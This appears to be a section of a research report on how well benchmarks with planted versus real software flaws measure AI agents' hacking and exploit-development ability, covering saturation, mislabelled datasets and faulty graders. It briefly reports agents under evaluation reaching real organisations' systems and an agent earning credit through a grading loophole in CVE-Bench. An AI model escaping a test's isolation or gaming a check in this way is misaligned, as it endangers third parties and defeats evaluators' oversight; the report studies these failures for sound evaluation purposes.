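AISI says the five-step attack needed skills similar to those its ranges test. That is plausible, but the exercise can't show that range scores predict success on such platforms. AISI does not name the models it used or give a score for each, so their results can't be compared with their range scores. Its engineers also used the models in different ways, sometimes approving every action, and may have contributed to some of the discoveries themselves. The number of flaws that remained is also unknown.

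A better version of this exercise would be fairly easy to design. Before repairing anything on the platform, AISI could run eight or ten models from several companies on it, with the same instructions and budget for each, and compare the results with the models' scores on its ranges. AISI would need several such platforms, since a single one might happen to suit a particular model.

### Do planted scores overstate or understate real ability?

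Astra scored 59% on planted scenarios and 38% on real systems, and Sol scored 27% and 15%. These gaps fit the evidence from static analysers, which might lead us to expect planted tests to exaggerate what agents can do. But the percentages depend on how hard the testers made each set. Irregular could raise the FrontierCyber score by adding easy targets. Some of its existing challenges may also have no solution, so an agent that fails to break into a phone may have had nothing to find, unlike an analyser that misses a published flaw.

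The results for Claude Mythos Preview suggest that the task matters more than whether somebody planted the flaw:

| Test | Flaws | What the agent has to do | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Planted | Solve competition puzzles | 100% |
| AISI's expert-level CTF tasks | Planted | Solve harder puzzles | 73% |
| CyberGym | Organic | Trigger a flaw from a description | 83% |
| ExploitGym without defences | Organic | Turn a triggering input into an exploit | 17% |
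| ExploitGym with defences | Organic | The same, against standard defences | 5% |

The model did better on CyberGym's organic flaws than on AISI's planted puzzles. Its lowest scores were for exploitation in real software, especially with defences on. A perfect score on Cybench would badly overstate its ability to do that. (The 5% assumes that it would not have solved any task with defences on that it had failed with them off. Different testers may also have used slightly different versions of the model.)

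The opposite error appears when we compare successive models. *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber results in Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, gives the Cybench scores of four Claude models, which we can put beside their scores on the two sets of organic flaws:

| Model | Cybench | CyberGym | ExploitGym without defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | 51% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 65% | – |
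| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 67% | 15 tasks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100% | 83% | 157 tasks |

Cybench and CyberGym ranked the models in the same order until scores on Cybench reached the maximum. Cybench then showed no difference between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, although Mythos Preview solved ten times as many tasks on ExploitGym. Anthropic no longer considers Cybench informative enough about its best models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, similarly says that early comparisons of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 missed a large gap in their ability to develop exploits because many of the benchmarks were nearly saturated. ExploitGym alone only partly supports a large gap, since these two models captured almost the same number of flags.

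Cybench's 100% overstates how often a model could exploit real software, and because models are tied at 100%, it also understates how much one has improved on another. The understatement is more dangerous for a company that uses the score to decide when to strengthen its safeguards, because the score would not show a large increase in ability. Saturation is not limited to planted tests. CyberGym, which uses organic flaws, is approaching its maximum, and the two Astra models saturated Zero Energy the first time AISI tested them.

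Agents' rankings have so far carried over to real software better than static analysers' did. One likely reason is that an analyser needs separate rules for each kind of flaw, so it can be excellent at the kinds in a test and useless at others, while a language model's general skill at reading code and carrying out long tasks helps with almost every target. Rankings would then agree closely across tests when the models differ greatly in general ability, as Sol and Astra probably do. They would agree much less for two leading models of similar ability, such as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, whose order changed between the Linux kernel and the rest of ExploitGym.

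## What can planted vulnerabilities measure better than real ones?

Planted flaws can show that an agent lacks an ability, because the testers know how many chances it had to succeed. If an agent finds nothing in a phone's operating system, there may have been nothing to find. But if it finds none of 30 unrelated planted flaws, all of which the testers have triggered, its true success rate on flaws like these is probably below about 10%.

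Lists of published flaws also provide a count, but an incomplete one. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) turned 40 published flaws in web applications, all rated critical, into tasks for agents. One agent, AutoGPT, solved more tasks without a description of the flaw than with one. Its logs showed that, without a description, it sometimes found easier flaws than the listed ones.

Fixed twins, which are copies of the code without the flaw, let testers count false alarms as well as misses. Real flaws also have twins, because developers repair them. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) tested models on pairs of flawed and repaired functions and found that GPT-4 did no better than guessing. But real repairs make less reliable twins. *R+R* (2025) studied a dataset for training models to repair flaws and found that some of the repairs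 in it were incomplete. Collections of real code also often treat a function as sound if the repair left it unchanged, although it may contain an unreported flaw. Someone who plants a flaw can make the two versions differ only in that flaw, though Juliet's pairs often differ in other ways.

### New, secret and adjustable tests

Testers can also plant flaws that no model has read about. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) planted new flaws in real open-source programs and tested whether agents could find and repair them. The agent gets the program and a description of the threats to it, but isn't told the type, number or location of the flaws. A repair counts only if it blocks the testers' exploits and leaves the program's existing functions working. The benchmark measures defence, but attackers also have to find flaws.

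The researchers published 100 of the 250 tasks and kept 150 private. Eleven agents ranked similarly on the two sets (rank correlation 0.82), and the average gap between an agent's two scores was 2.7 percentage points. Six agents did better on the public tasks and five on the private ones, as we would expect if no model had yet trained on the public tasks. If a later model did much better on the public set, memorisation would be a likely explanation.

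A planted flaw is no longer new once people publish solutions to it. Milner and colleagues cite a study in which agents solved 14.4% of an old collection of competition tasks but only 6.3% of tasks in live competitions. The live tasks may have been harder, but web search also raised one agent's score from 12.6% to 24.1%, and several of its flags came from public solutions.

Researchers who use real vulnerabilities can replace old tasks with recent ones, which makes memorisation less likely. *CVE-Factory* (2026), for example, describes LiveCVEBench, a continuously updated set of 190 tasks. But a CVE is public by definition, so an agent with web access may be able to look up the flaw on the day the task appears.

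Planted flaws also let testers change one thing at a time. *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on AutoPenBench, a set of hacking exercises. The agent must find a remote-login service on its usual port in one task and on an unusual port in another. AutoPenBench also has three versions of a path-traversal flaw, one with a weak filter that the agent must get past. If an agent solves the unfiltered versions but not the filtered one, the filter is the obvious explanation. Two real flaws usually differ in so many ways that testers couldn't tell which difference mattered.

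Finally, a planted flaw in a test copy endangers nobody, whereas testers who find a real zero-day have to keep it secret until the developers fix it. This advantage depends on isolating the test. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* describes two disclosures from 2026 in which agents under evaluation reached real organisations' systems.

### Wrong labels in collections of real flaws

Researchers usually build large collections of real vulnerabilities from developers' fixes, labeling every function that a fix changed as vulnerable. But developers often change other code at the same time. *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) gives the example of a fix to Zstandard, a compression library, that changed four functions. Three of them only gained debugging messages, but BigVul, a widely used collection, labels all four as vulnerable.

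Ding and colleagues compared how often such labels are right. They checked 50 functions from each of several collections and took the figures for BigVul, CVEFixes and DiverseVul from an earlier study:

| Collection | Functions labelled vulnerable that really are |
|---|---|
| CodeXGLUE | 24% |
| BigVul | 25% |
| CVEFixes | 52% |
| DiverseVul | 60% |
| PrimeVul | 86% or 92%, depending on the labelling method |
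| SVEN (labelled by hand) | 94% |

PrimeVul, Ding and colleagues' own collection, labels a function as vulnerable only if the repair changed no other function or the CVE record points to that function. SVEN is slightly more accurate but has only 803 vulnerable functions, compared with PrimeVul's 6,968.

These errors affect some of the evidence that planted tests exaggerate ability. The real functions on which GPT-4 scored 52–53% came from CVEFixes. If half of those functions were labeled vulnerable and only 52% of those labels were correct, a perfect detector would have scored about 76%. Mislabeled real functions may therefore explain part of the gap between scores on planted and real code.

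Duplicates distort scores in the other direction. In CVEFixes, 18.9% of the vulnerable functions in the test portion were exact copies of functions in the training portion, so a model could score well by remembering them. PrimeVul has no such copies, and its test code is newer than its training code. StarCoder2's F-score was 68% on BigVul but 3% on PrimeVul. We can't attribute the whole drop to better labels, because the two datasets differ in several ways. For example, only about 3% of PrimeVul's functions are vulnerable, so a detector that flagged every function would have an F-score of about 6%.

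Zhang and Chen checked vulnerability labels by running the code. They had an AI agent rebuild old versions of programs and try to trigger the supposed flaw in each of 35,849 functions from the BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul datasets. The agent confirmed 57% of the labels, rejected 19% and could not decide on most of the rest. Two researchers reviewed 581 of these cases without seeing the agent's decisions, and their judgments supported at least 90% of those decisions in every group.

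It is still unclear how inaccurate the labels are. On 92 functions from BigVul, the agent agreed with an earlier team of human reviewers 77% of the time, about as often as that team agreed with another human team. In most of the disagreements, the agent confirmed a flaw where the human reviewers saw none, partly because it accepted any real defect in the function, even if it was not the one in the CVE record.

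Correcting the labels lowered the F-scores of all five detectors that Zhang and Chen tested, by 4 to 27 points on BigVul and 5 to 9 points on DiverseVul. The drop may partly be because the corrected sets contain fewer vulnerable functions, which makes a high F-score harder to get.

Juliet's answer key had thousands of errors too. But many came from a few faulty templates, so NIST could correct them in bulk, whereas Zhang and Chen had to investigate real functions one at a time.

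### Which real flaws end up in a test?

Some collections contain only flaws that a particular kind of tool can find. The D2A dataset takes its labels from a static analyser's warnings, so it leaves out whatever the analyser misses. CyberGym-E2E has 920 tasks based on flaws from OSS-Fuzz. According to Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, these flaws cover only one of the ten categories in OWASP's list of the most serious web risks. Fuzzers mostly find errors that crash a program, and a missing permission check may never cause a crash.

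CVE-Bench has a different bias. It draws on CVEs from a six-week period in 2024, limited to those in free, open-source web applications that did not depend on a particular platform. Its developers also left out every flaw they could not reproduce, and they spent 5 to 24 hours setting up and exploiting each one they kept. Flaws that need unusual conditions are probably harder to reproduce, so the benchmark may contain too few of them.

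People who plant flaws also choose what to include, but they can deliberately fill gaps. CWE-bench covers all ten OWASP categories and 185 CWE types. As with Juliet, this breadth doesn't make it representative, so a score measures how wide a range of flaws an agent can find, but not how many it would find in an ordinary program.

### The audit of CVE-Bench

A test can misjudge whether an agent exploited a flaw, even if the flaw is real and correctly labeled. CVE-Bench's developers found several such mistakes when they audited their test against the checklist in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025). The checklist's main requirements are that an agent can complete a task only if it has the ability being tested, and that the test records a success only if the agent completed the task.

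In nine tasks, CVE-Bench recorded a success if a certain command appeared in the database's log, even if the database never ran it. In three others, the agent was supposed to make the application contact a forbidden server, but it also got credit for contacting the server directly. The developers noticed the second mistake because an agent built on GPT-4o kept succeeding at a task that should have been hard for it.

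ddkang reports that correcting the first mistake lowered agents' success rates by up to 32.5 percentage points, and correcting the second by up to 10. These figures are hard to reconcile with the number of tasks. Nine tasks out of 40 could lower an overall score by at most 22.5 points, and three could lower it by at most 7.5. Perhaps the developers calculated the rates over fewer tasks, or chance and other changes contributed.

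The published scores do not isolate the effect of the corrections either:

| | Without a description of the flaw | With a description |
|---|---|---|
| Original version: best agent using GPT-4o, 5 attempts | 13% | 25% |
| Version 2.1: simple agent using one of four newer models, 16 attempts | 15–20% | 28–38% |

The figures for version 2.1 come from Fan and colleagues. Scores were higher under the stricter grading, presumably because the models were newer and had more attempts. The audit must have used different agents or settings from those in the original paper, since a score of 25% cannot fall by 32.5 points.

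Version 2 also corrected other problems. Two tasks had counted a failed login as a success, and another had let anyone open the administrator's page without a password. The published files had also contained the secrets that agents were supposed to steal, so a model might have read them in training. The test now generates new secrets for each run.

Using real vulnerabilities did not cause any of these mistakes, and tests with planted ones can have bad success checks too. But a hidden flag is simpler to check than the eight kinds of damage that CVE-Bench accepts. Cybench met every requirement on the checklist for tasks and outcomes, although it had no safeguards against contamination. But Milner and colleagues later found no evidence of a genuine solution for 31% of the Cybench flags that agents recovered, so passing the checklist does not guarantee that successes are genuine.

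### Matching the test to the conclusion

The best kind of test depends on what we want to conclude from the score:

| Conclusion | Most useful test | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|
| The model has a basic skill | New planted tasks that isolate the skill | Records showing that the agent used the skill |
| The model lacks a basic skill | Easy planted tasks with a known solution | Good tools, enough time and no refusals |
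| One model is better than another | Planted and organic flaws, if the results agree | Many different tasks, with scores well below the maximum |
| The model would probably defeat a defended target | Organic flaws in current, defended systems | A sample of systems like the target |

Planted flaws are least useful for estimating an agent's probability of breaking into a particular company, because the score depends on how hard the testers made the flaws. A test on real flaws can estimate that probability, but only if the test systems and their defences resemble the company's.

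Comparisons between models are less sensitive to difficulty, because every model faces the same tasks. But small differences in score don't reliably show which model is better. The top four agents on CWE-bench scored between 64% and 67%. Gemini 4 Argon led on the public tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Muse Wonder tied for first on the private ones, so we can't tell from the test which of them is best.

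Private planted tasks are good for showing that a model has a skill, since it can't have memorised the answers. However, each result supports conclusions only about the skill the task tests. For example, finding a service on an unusual port shows that an agent can explore a network, but not that it could avoid being noticed.

### When is a failure informative?

On an easy task, a failure usually tells us more than a success. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a model can break into hardened browsers. If it can, it would almost certainly solve an easy planted task, say 99% of the time. If it can't, it might still solve the task 70% of the time. These percentages are only for illustration, but they lead to very different updates:

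| Result on the easy task | Chance that the model can break into hardened browsers |
|---|---|
| Success | 59% |
| Failure | 3% |
| Failure, if a fifth of all runs fail for unrelated reasons | 32% |

A success barely changes the estimate of a model's ability, because weak models often succeed too. If the test were reliable, a failure would nearly rule out the ability. But if one run in five fails for some other reason, such as a broken tool, a failure is much weaker evidence. Failures on several different tasks would be stronger evidence than a single failure, unless the same broken tool caused them all.

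Weak tools and small budgets are common reasons for failure. Fan and colleagues ran Qwen3-235B on AutoPenBench's 33 tasks. The model solved 13% in a single attempt and 24% in at least one of 16 attempts. With their system, which revises the agent's instructions and tools after each failure, it solved 64% within a similar number of attempts. Someone who saw only the first result would have badly underestimated what the model could do.

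A refusal is also weak evidence that an agent can't do a task. Vals AI counts refusals as failures in its cyber benchmark but marks the affected scores. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also count them as failures. Counting refusals as failures suits customers choosing a product but misleads anyone assessing what an attacker could do without the safeguards.

Agents sometimes fail because the test is broken. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes repairs to Terminal-Bench, a test of general computer work, that raised the average success rate on one task from 5% to 80%. Most of the earlier failures on that task were therefore not mainly due to the agents. Zhu, Jin and colleagues recommend checking for broken tasks if agents consistently fail at easy ones, and providing an automatic solver to prove that each task can be solved.

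A solver can't reveal every problem. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026) audited a simulated network in which agents defend against attacks. The simulator ignores any instruction sent to a defender that is still carrying out its last one, but deducts a point for some of these ignored instructions. The documented observations don't show whether a defender is busy. When the auditors turned off one defender's own check for this, it lost about 100 points per episode. An agent that chose sensible defences could therefore score badly because it didn't keep track of how long its actions took.

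Easy tasks remain useful after the best models have solved nearly all of them. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) makes this argument about a programming test on which the strongest systems fail fewer than 1% of tasks. Small differences between those systems mean little, but if a new product fails a task that all recent systems solve, its developers should find out why.

### Proposals for combining planted and real flaws

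Test designers can plant real flaws in new programs. ZeroDayBench, one of the benchmarks that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues compare, has 22 tasks made this way and gives agents five different amounts of information. Moving a flaw makes it harder to reuse a published solution, though a model might still recognise a famous one.

CWE-bench plants new flaws in real programs. Every program also had a published CVE, and the graders reject the published repair, so an agent can't pass by remembering it. But Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues do not report how well the agents repaired the original CVEs, so we don't know whether the agents that were best at repairing the planted flaws were also best at repairing the real ones.

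AutoPenBench has 22 tasks with constructed vulnerabilities and 11 based on published CVEs. Agents use the same tools and submit flags in the same way for both, which removes some of the differences that usually complicate comparisons between planted and real vulnerabilities. However, Fan and colleagues give each model a single score for all 33 tasks, so their results do not show whether success on the constructed tasks predicted success on the CVE-based ones.

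Irregular has come closest to checking private planted tests against real systems by running the same models on CyScenarioBench and FrontierCyber, but it has published results on both for only two models.
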